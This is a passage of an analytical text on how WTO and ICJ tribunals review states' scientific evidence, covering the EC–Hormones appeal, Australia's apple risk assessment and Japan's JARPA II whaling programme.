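Two of the six scientists, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped write JECFA's assessments of the hormones. Boisseau was a member of JECFA when it evaluated each of the six hormones, and he chaired its 1999 session on the three natural ones. Boobis was a joint rapporteur at that session and again in 2000, when JECFA evaluated MGA. Europe's risk assessment explicitly questioned JECFA's work and declined to follow it, so the panel was asking both scientists to judge an assessment that criticised work they had contributed to.

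Europe had repeatedly objected to the panel consulting experts who had worked on JECFA's reports. The panel replied that it would be a pity to lose internationally recognised specialists, and that people who had worked on the reports could help it understand them. It also said that scientists are used to peer review and will change their minds when shown convincing new evidence. Canada added that JECFA reaches its conclusions by consensus, so no member has a personal stake in them.

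None of this satisfied the WTO Appellate Body. It objected that the panel had gone well beyond JECFA's work and asked the two men whether Europe's risk assessment was adequate. An expert asked that question would naturally compare the two assessments and defend his own. Members who join a consensus could also be expected to identify with it, especially if they chaired the meeting. The Appellate Body did not doubt the men's qualifications, and it expected experts to hold strong views on their subject.

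The record supported this. Asked about progesterone, Boisseau quoted JECFA's conclusion that the hormone does not damage genes. He noted that Europe's committee had found too few data to estimate the risk, and concluded that Europe's evidence did not support its position. Asked whether there was enough information for a risk assessment of the five hormones under the provisional ban, Boobis said he could speak for JECFA and that it had thought there was. Boisseau also answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions and Boobis 45, while none of the other four experts answered more than 31.

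The Appellate Body found that consulting these experts had violated Europe's right to a fair procedure and compromised the panel's independence, a further breach of Article 11. It said in paragraph 484 that this finding alone could invalidate the panel's conclusions on the science.

The Appellate Body did not treat every connection as disqualifying, and it accepted the panel's decision to dismiss two of Europe's objections. Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but Europe offered no evidence that these companies had links to makers of veterinary drugs or of the hormones in dispute. Boisseau had once told the French Senate that the natural hormones were safe, but he was talking about medical treatment of animals. Under this approach, an expert's past statements or funding count against the expert only if they bear on the disputed question, as writing the assessment under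 attack clearly does.

The rule makes it harder to find experts in small fields, where the leading specialists are likely to have sat on the main international committee. The Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty of finding experts to whom nobody objects, but held that this difficulty could not override the parties' right to a fair hearing. A panel could reduce the problem by hearing committee members as witnesses about their own report and asking other scientists about the state's assessment. In this case, the Appellate Body thought the panel had given its experts so much latitude that it could hardly have confined the two to JECFA's work.

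### When old evidence becomes insufficient

For the other five hormones, Europe had to show that the scientific evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment. The WTO panel thought this was hard to show, because JECFA had already completed risk assessments for all five, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission had based international standards on four of them. The panel accepted that new research can cast doubt on old evidence, but it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge".

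Europe objected that if a respectable minority of scientists could justify a permanent ban, they should also be able to show that the existing evidence was inadequate, and that a single good study might be enough to do so. Canada saw no inconsistency. It said that a state with a minority view strong enough to support a risk assessment should carry one out, and that Article 5.7 was for cases in which nobody could do an assessment.

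The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to rare upheavals in basic theory. Small advances do not make good evidence insufficient, but the Appellate Body found the panel's test too strict because its wording could require an upheaval. Under paragraph 703, a state may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source "puts into question the relationship" between the existing evidence and the conclusions about risk, even if the new evidence does not prove those conclusions wrong.

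A 1994 study by Klein and colleagues illustrates the difference. They had developed a test for oestradiol about a hundred times more sensitive than the older ones, and it found much lower natural levels in young children. If a child's body makes less of a hormone than scientists had believed, the same residue in meat raises the child's level by a larger proportion. One of the panel's experts, Dr Sippell, called the advance in methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data were insufficient. Even Boobis, who doubted that the new method had been adequately validated, accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than previously thought.

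The panel dismissed the study because it did not overturn fundamental precepts, and because it had measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. The Appellate Body accepted that the study had measured only oestradiol, but pointed out that uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels was part of Europe's reason for setting no safe level for any of the six hormones. It did not say that the finding had a bearing on the other five, but it said the panel should have explored whether it did.

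The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that a state's chosen level of protection has no bearing on whether the evidence is sufficient. A state that wants more protection than the international standard offers may need to study questions that JECFA did not, such as effects on a particularly sensitive group. The United States and Canada had accepted at the hearing that the chosen level of protection could play some part in framing a risk assessment. But a state cannot declare the evidence insufficient simply because it is cautious, and its judgement must remain "a rigorous and objective process".

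An opponent may still use JECFA's assessments as evidence that enough is known, and the state defending its measure may rebut them. The assessments do not raise the legal threshold the state must meet.

Europe still had to meet the other conditions in Article 5.7 after the ruling. A state that acts provisionally should be able to say what evidence is missing and how it intends to get it. The Appellate Body described the insufficiency of evidence as temporary, lasting until the state obtains what it needs for a more objective assessment. It did not decide whether Europe was meeting the conditions five years after the directive.

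### No ruling on the ban

The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both the permanent ban and the provisional one. It then considered whether it could settle the matter itself, as it had in earlier disputes when the panel had made enough findings of fact or the parties did not dispute the facts. It said that the panel's analysis was too flawed and the facts too contested, so it made no finding on whether either ban complied with the SPS Agreement.

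The Appellate Body had no power to remand the case, so it recommended that the parties start new proceedings without delay to determine whether Europe had complied with the 1998 ruling against it. That ruling stayed in force in the meantime. Europe also lost its claim that the sanctions had become unlawful, because it had not shown that it had ended the breach.

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), a briefing for American legislators, describes the outcome as a mixed ruling that let the United States continue its sanctions and Europe maintain its ban. That is a fair summary of the practical effect, but the Appellate Body did not decide whether the ban complied with WTO rules, so Europe could not claim that any WTO ruling had approved it.

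In January 2009 the United States announced changes to its list of sanctions, including higher duties on some products, but delayed them while the two governments negotiated. They signed a memorandum in May 2009. The United States suspended its duties, and Europe kept its ban but opened its market to more beef from cattle raised without the hormones, including a duty-free quota of 45,000 tonnes.

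After two appeals and more than a decade of argument about cancer, the parties settled on an import quota, but it was also open to other exporters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American beef industry complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling the quota, and in December 2016 the United States took steps towards restoring its duties. The WTO case did not resume, and the American government's page on it, USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, lists it as "Concluded".

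### Could any outlier justify a trade barrier?

One worry about the 2008 test is that almost any health scare has a well-credentialed scientist behind it. If a government needs only one, the requirement of a scientific basis restrains very little. The National Agricultural Law Center reads the ruling more favourably, as allowing states more individual measures while still seeking rigorous scientific review.

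The text partly supports that reading. The work must have the methodological rigour that other scientists in the field expect, so credentials alone are not enough. Dr Lucier's estimate from the first case would probably still fail because it lacked research on residues in meat, and the WTO Appellate Body still required evidence on the specific risk. A state also cannot justify a provisional measure by citing disagreement among scientists or the fact that more research is always possible (paragraphs 677 and 702).

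A harder case is a careful study by respected researchers that twenty equally careful studies contradict. Under the usual statistical conventions, about one in twenty studies of a harmless substance will seem to show an effect by chance. A government that wanted a trade barrier could wait for such a study or fund enough research to make one likely. Paragraph 591 directs a panel to the evidence the state relied on but gives no guidance on the evidence it passed over.

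Article 5.2 of the SPS Agreement partly addresses this objection by requiring a risk assessment to take the available scientific evidence into account. A state that ignored twenty contrary studies would struggle to show that it had done so, and its reasoning would hardly count as "objective" under the third step. Europe's own record is also better than the objection might suggest. The panel found that Europe's committee had considered the studies that the United States accused it of overlooking, and the committee reported negative results for some of the hormones that Europe wanted to ban.

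The test's strictness in practice depends mostly on the third step, which requires the evidence to give "sufficient support" to the state's conclusions. Guttenplan testified that oestradiol in meat had a reasonable potential for harm, but that the evidence of actual harm was weak. Europe had a good argument that potential was enough, since the SPS Agreement's definition of risk assessment for substances in food mentions potential but not likelihood. A sceptical panel could answer that weak evidence about residues in meat does not sufficiently support a permanent ban. The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis, so it never decided between these arguments.

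## 2010: Australian apples and the review of a risk assessor's reasoning

The 2008 hormones ruling left open how strict a WTO panel should be when it checks whether the evidence supports a state's conclusions. The Appellate Body returned to the issue in 2010, in a dispute about apples. Australia had banned New Zealand apples in 1921, after fire blight, the disease in Japan's apple case, reached Auckland. New Zealand asked for access in 1986, 1989 and 1995 without success. It asked a fourth time in January 1999, and Australia then began a formal risk analysis. The analysis went through three drafts and two Senate inquiries before a government agency, Biosecurity Australia, published the final version in November 2006.

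The analysis recommended admitting the apples under strict conditions, and New Zealand challenged 16 of these. The 16 conditions were meant to keep out the disease fire blight, the fungus European canker, and the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly whose larvae feed on apple leaves. For example, fruit had to come from orchards without symptoms of fire blight and be disinfected. As Schropp (2012) explains in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, the conditions were so strict and expensive that New Zealand would not agree to the procedures for meeting them, so the ban continued in practice.

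Little trade was at stake. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), New Zealand's industry expected to sell Australia at most NZ$21.7 million of apples a year, about 5% of its apple exports. In August 2010 the WTO panel ruled against the conditions for all three pests. Australia accepted the ruling on canker and appealed on the other two.

### How Australia estimated the risk

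Biosecurity Australia called its method "semi-quantitative". It used numbers for the likelihood that a pest would arrive and spread, and words for the damage it would do. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010) describes the method in detail. For fire blight it worked like this:

1. Importation: the agency followed the apples through eight steps from the orchard to the Australian border and estimated how many would pick up or lose the bacteria at each. It concluded that 3.9% of imported apples would carry them.
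2. Proximity: it estimated how likely the places that handle or discard apples were to be near plants that can catch the disease.
3. Exposure: it estimated the chance that bacteria from one infested apple would reach such a plant.
4. Establishment and spread: it estimated the chance that the disease would then take hold and travel.
5. Combination: most of these estimates were ranges, so a computer program drew values from them at random, thousands of times, and combined them with the expected volume of trade.

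The median estimate was about a 4.5% chance of an outbreak each year, or roughly one every 22 years. The agency's scale classed this as "very low". The agency rated the consequences "high", and its table combined the two ratings into a "low" overall risk. Australia's chosen level of protection allowed only a "very low" risk, so the result was one category above the limit. If the overall risk had been rated "very low", Australia would have needed no conditions for fire blight.

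### What "negligible" meant in numbers

For exposure, the agency used its standard range for "negligible" events, which was zero to one in a million. It described these as events that "would almost certainly not occur". It applied a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally probable, so the average value was one in two million.

That is a tiny probability for one apple, but the agency expected between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million. If something has a one in two million chance of happening to each of 150 million apples, it will happen about 75 times a year. Only infested apples can pass on fire blight, so the number of transfers is smaller:

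| Apples imported a year | Infested apples (3.9%) | Expected transfers at the average value | Expected transfers at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.95 million | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 150 million | 5.85 million | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 400 million | 15.6 million | 7.8 | 15.6 |

These figures cover one group of host plants, such as commercial orchards, and assume that every infested apple ends up near those plants. The agency's estimates for proximity, establishment and spread reduced the final probability to 4.5%. But about three transfers a year is still high for an event that would almost certainly not occur.

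Australia could fairly answer that the description applied to a single apple, and that rare events do happen when there are enough opportunities. The multiplication is sound, but the average depends only on the top of the range, whatever the true probability is. Suppose the true chance of transfer is one in a billion, which is within Australia's range. With 5.85 million infested apples, a transfer would happen about once every 170 years. The uniform distribution produces 500 times as many transfers, because only one draw in a thousand is as low as one in a billion.

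The WTO panel found that combining this range with a uniform distribution overestimated the likelihood of negligible events. One of its experts on pest risk, Dr Sgrillo, recommended a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value. The other, Dr Schrader, called the uniform distribution the least realistic of the three the agency used. She also said it was useful when uncertainty is high and nobody knows the most likely value, which was the agency's reason for choosing it.

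The shape of the distribution probably mattered less than its maximum. A triangular distribution with the same limits and a peak close to zero has an average of about one in three million, so switching to it would cut the expected transfers by only a third. New Zealand had objected to the maximum as well. According to the Third World Network, which reports on trade negotiations and disputes, New Zealand also argued that Australia had overestimated the volume of trade.

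The panel also found too little evidence for the fire blight estimates at four of the eight importation steps, including the assumption that the bacteria were present in every orchard that supplied fruit. It found that New Zealand had not proved its case on two other steps.

Biosecurity Australia had originally estimated that 4.1% of apples would carry the midge. Data that New Zealand supplied in 2005 put the figure at 0.13%, about a thirtieth of that, and the agency considered both figures. The panel found that the agency had not properly considered whether the midges in the cocoons were alive, how many of them parasites would kill, or where in Australia the climate would suit them. Adult midges also have a harder time finding a mate because they live only a few days and emerge over a long period.

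### A range that scientists would accept

On appeal, Australia argued that the panel had examined these estimates too closely. Under the 2008 test, a panel asks only whether the underlying science is legitimate by the standards of the scientific community. Australia wanted the same test for each expert estimate leading to the final conclusion, so that an estimate would stand if it fell "within a range that could be considered legitimate". Only the final conclusion would then have to rest on objective and coherent reasoning.

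Australia's request was reasonable. If nobody has measured how often pickers contaminate clean fruit, one competent scientist may estimate 0.5% and another 2%, and a panel of trade officials has no obvious way to choose between them. New Zealand replied that Australia's test was "designed to shelter the IRA [the risk analysis] from effective review". The American trade office, USTR, also urged the Appellate Body to reject the test.

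The WTO Appellate Body rejected Australia's argument because it treated evidence and reasoning as the same thing. The evidence is the scientific and technical works that the risk assessor consulted, and the light test of legitimacy applies only to these. The reasoning is what the assessor does with them, including every estimate it makes. A panel reviews the reasoning more closely, asking whether the evidence sufficiently supports each conclusion.

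In the flower example, a published experiment on how well beetles survive cold storage is evidence, while the plant health agency's estimate that 2% of shipments will contain a live beetle is reasoning. Under Australia's test, a panel could find the experiment legitimate and the 2% figure acceptable to some scientists without asking how the agency got from one to the other.

The Appellate Body also saw no way to review a final conclusion without reviewing the steps that lead to it. Biosecurity Australia had given no separate reasons for its overall result, which came from combining the individual estimates. If the panel had been unable to examine those estimates, it would have had "virtually no basis" for reviewing the analysis.

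Another argument against Australia's test, which the Appellate Body did not make, is that small overstatements compound when an assessor multiplies estimates together. If each of five estimates is twice the best guess, but still within a range that scientists would accept, their product is 32 times the product of the best guesses.

The ruling added little to the protection that minority scientific views gained in 2008, because nobody asked the Appellate Body to decide whether Australia's underlying evidence was legitimate.

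### When the assessor fills a gap with judgement

A six-person team produced the risk analysis. Where evidence was limited, or the biology varied too much for a firm figure, the team relied on expert judgement. The panel accepted that an assessor may do this, but said that judgement was no substitute for data. It complained that the team had discussed many factors at length but given little information on how it turned that discussion into numbers.

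Australia argued that the words "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1 gave an assessor flexibility when there was little evidence. It also cited two international plant health standards, which it said required an assessor to state where it had used judgement and what uncertainty made this necessary, but not to explain how it had reached a particular figure.

The Appellate Body disagreed. The standards call for assessors to document the whole process, so that others can see the sources and the rationale in a dispute. The Appellate Body held that the agency should have explained how it reached its judgements, and that those judgements had to rest on the available scientific evidence. Article 5.1 allows some flexibility for practical difficulties, but it does not excuse an assessor from relying on that evidence. In several places, the team had used its own judgement even though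 evidence was available.

According to the Appellate Body, a state that carries out a full risk assessment has already decided that there is enough evidence for one. A state that thinks the evidence is insufficient can adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7. But the Appellate Body had held in *Japan – Apples* that unresolved uncertainty alone does not make evidence insufficient, so a state with patchy evidence may have to do a full assessment, fill the gaps with judgement and defend each judgement later.

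The ruling doesn't specify how much explanation is enough. Dr Deckers, one of the panel's fire blight experts, thought that an "overall chance of 1% seems to be rather high" for contamination during picking. To document such an estimate well, risk assessors might list the relevant orchard studies, explain how New Zealand's picking practices differed from those in the studies, and record the estimate each team member gave before they agreed on a figure. A reviewer could then check these steps for mistakes. But even a careful scientist may be unable to explain why she chose 1% instead of 0.7%.

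### Small flaws and favourable testimony

Australia also complained that the panel had not asked whether any single flaw was serious enough to undermine the whole analysis. The Appellate Body held that a panel may consider flaws together. It also held that this panel had found enough flaws to reject the analysis, although the panel had not explicitly weighed how serious each one was.

This is hard on a state whose errors might not have changed the result. But to find out whether they did, the panel would have had to choose better values and run the model again, which comes close to doing its own risk assessment.

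Australia's other complaint was that the panel had ignored testimony that supported its case, as the panel in the hormones case had done. Both fire blight experts, Dr Deckers and Dr Paulin, had said that the potential consequences of the disease could be rated "high", the rating Biosecurity Australia had given. The panel discussed neither statement and relied on Dr Paulin's criticism that some of the scores behind the rating were exaggerated.

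The Appellate Body said the panel's reasoning would have been clearer if the panel had dealt with these statements, but it found no breach of Article 11. Dr Deckers had added that the consequences would depend on local climate, and Dr Paulin had been thinking of the international consequences. More importantly, the panel's job was to decide whether Australia's reasoning supported its rating, whatever the correct rating was. A state can therefore lose because its reasoning does not support its conclusion, even if the panel's own experts share that conclusion.

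The decision also limited how far a losing state could rely on the 2008 hormones ruling. A panel's failure to discuss one expert's statement will "rarely, if ever" be enough to invalidate its assessment of the facts. In the hormones case, the panel's neglect of testimony had been only one part of a wider failure to apply the right standard of review.

### Too much caution about alternatives

The Appellate Body thought the panel had been too deferential on one point. New Zealand argued under Article 5.6, which prohibits unnecessarily restrictive measures, that Australia could achieve its chosen level of protection against fire blight by admitting only mature apples without symptoms. When the panel considered New Zealand's alternatives, it repeatedly warned itself against conducting de novo review. The Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced", as quoted in a post on a trade law blog,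 *Australia - Apples* (2010).

Under Article 5.1 a panel reviews an assessment that a state has already made, while under Article 5.6 it has to decide whether another measure would work. Schropp reports that the Appellate Body reversed the panel's reasoning on this point and tried to decide the issue itself, but could not complete the analysis.

When a panel reviews the risk assessment, it must not make its own estimate of the risk from imported apples. But it can hardly decide whether a milder measure would reduce that risk enough without some view of how large it is.

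### Australia thinks again

The WTO's members adopted both reports on 17 December 2010, according to a record kept by the University of Reading. Australia then produced a new draft assessment in less than six months. The draft concluded that New Zealand's standard commercial practices were enough to meet Australia's level of protection against all three pests, and recommended no additional quarantine measures. The 90-year ban ended in August 2011.

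The reversal is only weak evidence that the earlier estimates were too high, because Australia had a legal duty to comply and good reason to reach a conclusion that would end the dispute.

### Can a panel check the reasoning without judging the science?

Lewis (2011), in *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*, views the ruling favourably, writing that it clarified how panels should balance deference and thoroughness. The case is some evidence that the two-part review is workable, because the panel went through the analysis step by step, rejected some of New Zealand's objections and gave reasons that the Appellate Body could examine.

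Jacqueline Peel is more critical, arguing in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* (2012) that the case law lacks a principled reason for its level of deference. In the apple ruling, for example, the Appellate Body defended light review of the evidence on the ground that panels are poorly suited to scientific research. But a panel of trade officials is also poorly suited to judging whether orchard studies support an estimate of 1%, so the same lack of expertise would seem to call for deference to the risk assessor's reasoning too.

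One possible answer is that adjudicators are used to examining other people's reasons, and can notice a missing explanation in a field they don't know. Another is that a state could justify almost any barrier if nobody checked how it got from the evidence to its conclusions. These are good reasons for some review of the reasoning, but they do not settle how strict that review should be.

Schropp also thinks the Appellate Body gave panels too little guidance on scientific uncertainty. He argues that risk assessments inevitably contain judgement calls and subjective trade-offs, and that some of these should be off limits to outside review. Deciding which ones would be hard. Australia's uniform distribution could count as a permissible choice, since the agency said it did not know the most likely value, or as a mistake, since it gave such a high average probability to events the agency considered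 almost impossible.

Catherine Button had raised a more basic doubt before either ruling. In *Power to Protect* (2004), she argued that a tribunal that closely examines an assessor's methodology does much the same thing as one that reviews the substance of the evidence.

How far she is right depends on the kind of error. A panel needs no plant science to notice that the agency's description of an event doesn't fit the number it used, or that the agency never explained where a figure came from. It needs a little to see that an analysis of a climate-sensitive insect must consider climate. But when an expert says that 1% is "rather high", he is comparing it with his own estimate, and a panel that relies on him is to some extent preferring his science to the state's. If an assessor explains a figure more fully, a panel can test more of the reasoning before it has to ask an expert whether the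 figure seems too high.

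## 2014: The ICJ asks whether Japan's whaling programme was reasonable

By 2010 the WTO had a detailed method for reviewing a state's science, but the ICJ had no comparable method. It had largely avoided the scientific questions in two well-known environmental disputes.

### A dam on the Danube and a mill on the River Uruguay

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the project endangered the river's ecology and Hungary's drinking water, and the dispute reached the ICJ after Slovakia became independent. Both states submitted extensive scientific evidence. In its 1997 judgment the Court said it did not need to determine whose science was better founded. Hungary was pleading necessity, a defence that requires a grave and imminent danger, and the Court held that the dangers Hungary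 described were too uncertain and too far off. The judges could therefore rule on a legal condition, although they still had to form some view of the evidence to decide that the dangers were uncertain.

The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 was harder to decide this way. Argentina accused Uruguay of breaking a 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay, their shared border, by authorising pulp mills that would pollute the river. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and inform Argentina as the treaty required, but had not broken its duties to protect the river. Both states had put scientists on their legal teams, so the scientists addressed the judges as advocates and nobody cross-examined them. The International Court of Justice (2018) later recalled that the judges would have found it more useful to hear them as expert witnesses, whom the other side and the Court could question.

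Two judges voted against the finding on pollution because they thought the Court had no sound way of reaching it. The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argues that no ordinary court could judge without expert help whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model suits a river, or what chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. The two judges complained that the majority had asked "a few token questions" and then ruled, on one point after another, that the evidence did not support Argentina's claims. Because Argentina had the burden of proof, any science the Court could not follow in effect counted against it.

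The two dissenters, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, thought the Court should have told the parties to bring experts for questioning, or appointed its own under Article 50 of its Statute. In 1948 it had appointed three naval experts to help determine whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. They also criticised the Court's practice, described by its former president Robert Jennings, of often employing cartographers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. They called these advisers "experts fantômes", or phantom experts, and thought them tolerable only on marginal points, because the parties cannot answer advice they never see.

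Another judge, Yusuf, compared the Court's reluctance to a case almost 60 years earlier, in which a dissenting judge had wanted the Court to send its own expert (*Pulp Mills (Decl. Yusuf)*, 2010).

The joint dissent held up the WTO as the best model. But the second hormones case had shown that judges who appoint experts must still decide how closely to review a state's decision. The ICJ had to settle that question in its next big scientific case.

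### The moratorium and its exception

The dispute in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) goes back to a ban on commercial whaling. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits. In 1982 the IWC adopted a limit of zero for all commercial whaling. Japan objected, so the limit did not bind it, but it withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia said that Japan did so under threat of American trade sanctions.

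Article VIII of the convention allows a government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The moratorium does not apply to whaling under such a permit, and the permit holder may sell the meat. The IWC's Scientific Committee, made up mainly of scientists nominated by member states, comments on proposed permits but cannot block them.

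Japan began a research programme called JARPA in the 1987–88 season, as soon as the moratorium applied to it. Over 18 years, Japan killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales under JARPA. JARPA II followed without a break in 2005. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. In its last years, JARPA had taken about 400 minke whales a year and no fin whales or humpbacks.

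According to Japan's research plan, JARPA II would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the boundaries between whale stocks, and improve the rules for managing minke whales. The competition model drew on the idea that earlier hunting of the larger whales had left more krill for the minke, and that the larger species were now recovering and eating more of it. The ships followed routes fixed in advance. If the crew met a lone whale of a target species within three nautical miles of the route, they killed it. If they met a group, they killed two of the whales, chosen at random.

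Australia sued Japan in May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling disguised as science. New Zealand intervened and supported much of Australia's reading of the convention.

### Japan changes its position

The parties disagreed at first about who decides whether a programme is "for purposes of scientific research". Japan said that the state issuing the permit was in the best position to judge and had a "margin of appreciation", meaning some latitude in its decision. Japan argued that the Court could ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary or capricious", "manifestly unreasonable" or made in bad faith. In Japan's view, the Court's role was "to secure the integrity of the process by which the decision is made", not to review the decision itself.

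Australia replied that the convention's system of collective management would be ineffective if the Court reviewed only for good faith. It wanted the Court to look at objective evidence, such as the programme's design, implementation and results. New Zealand said the question was simply whether a state had complied with a treaty, which was for the Court to decide.

Near the end of the hearings, Japan agreed with the other two states that the test was whether a decision was "objectively reasonable", or "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". Japan quoted the second phrase from the WTO's 2008 hormones appeal.

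This concession made Australia's case much easier to prove. Under Japan's original position, Australia would have had to show something close to dishonesty or absurdity. Once Japan accepted that its decision needed coherent reasoning, Australia could win by showing that the reasoning was missing.

### The test

The International Court of Justice held that Article VIII lets a state refuse a permit or set conditions on it, but that whether the killing is for purposes of scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It then set out a test in two steps:

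1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. In its use of lethal methods, are the programme's design and implementation reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives?

Paragraph 88 of the judgment lists evidence that may bear on the second step:

- decisions about whether to use lethal methods
- the scale of the killing
- the method for choosing sample sizes
- how the target sample compares with the actual catch
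- the programme's time frame
- its scientific output
- how far it coordinates with related research

The Court called this standard "an objective one". It expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain the objective basis for its decision. But it would not resolve disputes about scientific or whaling policy, judge how important Japan's objectives were, or decide whether the programme was the best way to achieve them.

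The ICJ did not explain in its judgment where the test came from. Like a WTO panel, the court left the scientific work to the state and reviewed the reasoning, but it was reviewing a research programme rather than a risk assessment. A risk assessment ends in a claim about the world, such as that residues in meat may cause cancer, and a WTO panel asks whether the evidence supports that claim. A research programme starts from an unanswered question, so the ICJ took Japan's questions as given and asked whether killing this many whales was a reasonable way to answer them.

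The motives of individual officials did not matter under this test. The Court accepted that governments often pursue several goals with one policy, and that selling whale meat to pay for research does not by itself make the research a pretence. But the research objectives alone had to justify the programme, so a state may not raise money by killing more whales than its research reasonably requires.

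Japan passed the first step easily. Australia, relying on its expert Marc Mangel, had proposed four criteria for scientific research: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court thought these criteria described what one expert regarded as well-conceived research and did not interpret the treaty. It declined to offer its own definition. It found that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research because scientists systematically collected and analysed data on subjects within the IWC's research categories.

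### Whether to kill whales at all

The Court heard conflicting evidence about the value of the data Japan collected from dead whales. Australia's experts doubted the reliability of the ear plugs that Japan used to estimate age, and saw little point in examining the stomach contents of animals whose diet was already known. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, disagreed. The Court treated this as a difference of scientific opinion and did not resolve it. Everyone accepted that researchers cannot examine internal organs without killing the whale, so the Court found that using lethal methods was not unreasonable in itself.

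The Court was more critical of how Japan had made the decision. The IWC had passed resolutions asking states to consider non-lethal methods, and Japan accepted that it had to give these resolutions due regard. Japan also said it killed no more whales than it considered necessary. This implied that someone had studied alternatives such as satellite tags and biopsies, and one of the judges asked Japan for that study.

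Japan pointed to two documents. The first, a single page from 1997, summarised opposing views within the Scientific Committee. The second, an unpublished 2007 paper written after JARPA II had begun, discussed the earlier programme and gave conclusions without analysis. It also described lethal methods as more desirable because they "could recover the cost for research". The Court found no evidence that Japan had examined whether it could kill fewer whales and make more use of non-lethal methods.

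### How many whales a question needs

The parties argued at greatest length about sample sizes. The International Court of Justice reconstructed how Japan's scientists had set them:

1. They chose what to measure, such as the pregnancy rate.
2. They chose how to measure it, for example by examining ear plugs to find a whale's age.
3. They calculated how many whales each measurement needed. This depends on the accuracy they want, the size of the change they hope to detect, and the number of years they allow.
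4. They picked one sample size for each measurement from the results.
5. They picked one overall number for each species.

Australia accepted the equation behind the calculations. Its complaint was about how Japan had picked its numbers from the results. The Court illustrated the problem with a table from Japan's plan on the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. If that share starts at 90%, these are the whales needed each year to detect a decline:

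| Yearly change to detect | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| −1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| −2% | 348 | 45 |
| −3% | 138 | 18 |

Japan's researchers chose to look for a fall of 1.5% over six years, which requires a sample of 663 whales a year. Detecting the same fall over twelve years would require 87 a year.

The period makes such a difference because doubling it gives twice as many data points and spreads them over twice the time. In a simple statistical model of a trend, precision rises with the number of points and with the square of the time they span, so doubling the period should cut the yearly sample needed to about an eighth. Japan's figures come close to that. The six-year version would kill 3,978 whales in total, and the twelve-year version 1,044.

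A shorter study has the advantage of revealing a decline sooner, and whale stock managers may need to know quickly. The Court asked whether the evidence showed a reasonable basis for Japan's choices. It said it was in no position to decide whether one research period or rate of change had scientific advantages over another.

For minke whales, Japan used a six-year period throughout and chose rates of change that kept producing a total of about 850. Six measurements determined that total, but Japan's plan explained its choice of rate in any detail for only one, the age at sexual maturity. Japan also changed its reasons for the six-year period during the case. It first said that it needed three data points from each area, which its ships visited every other season. At the hearings it said that six years matched the Scientific Committee's review of JARPA II, then withdrew this and said that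 the period matched the review period for the IWC's procedure for setting catch limits. Walløe also gave the last explanation, but called the choice "arbitrary".

The Court did not find six years unreasonable, and it acknowledged that a lack of transparency does not prove that a decision had no scientific justification. But it said the evidence should show why 850 was a reasonable number when other sample sizes would have required killing far fewer whales. Because that evidence was missing, the Court gave more credence to Australia's theory that Japan had started with the number of whales it wanted and "retro-fitted" the science.

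### Fifty whales where the plan needed 131

Japan's samples of fin and humpback whales, by contrast, were too small. Japan used a twelve-year period for these species because a six-year period would have required large samples. Even over twelve years, Japan stated in its plan, detecting a particular change in the age at sexual maturity would take at least 131 whales of each species a year, but the target was 50. Japan never explained whether its scientists had accepted a less accurate result or decided to look for a larger change.

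The International Court of Justice went slightly too far when it concluded that the samples were too small to produce statistically useful results. Precision usually depends on the square root of the sample size, so the smallest detectable change would be about 60% larger with 50 whales than with 131, and some researchers might accept that. But Japan did not make this argument, and the Court could hardly make it on Japan's behalf.

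Walløe, Japan's own witness, added that the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived". Most fin whales live north of the research area, and Japan's ships could handle only the smaller ones, so the sample could not be random.

These faults also weakened the case for the larger minke sample, which Japan had justified by its plan to model competition among the three species. If the data on fin and humpback whales would be inadequate, or unavailable for twelve years, the competition model was a poor reason to kill 850 minke whales a year on a six-year schedule.

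The differences between the two programmes did not explain the increase either. The Court found that JARPA and JARPA II had much the same subjects, aims and methods. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee completed its final review of JARPA, to avoid a gap in the data, it said. Japan took 853 minke whales in JARPA II's first year, and the Court asked why, if the aim was to avoid a gap, it had not started with at most 440, the upper limit in JARPA's last season.

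### What the ships caught

After the first season the catches fell far below the plan.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 | About 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 (10 in each of the first two years) | 18 over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 (none in the first two years) | None |

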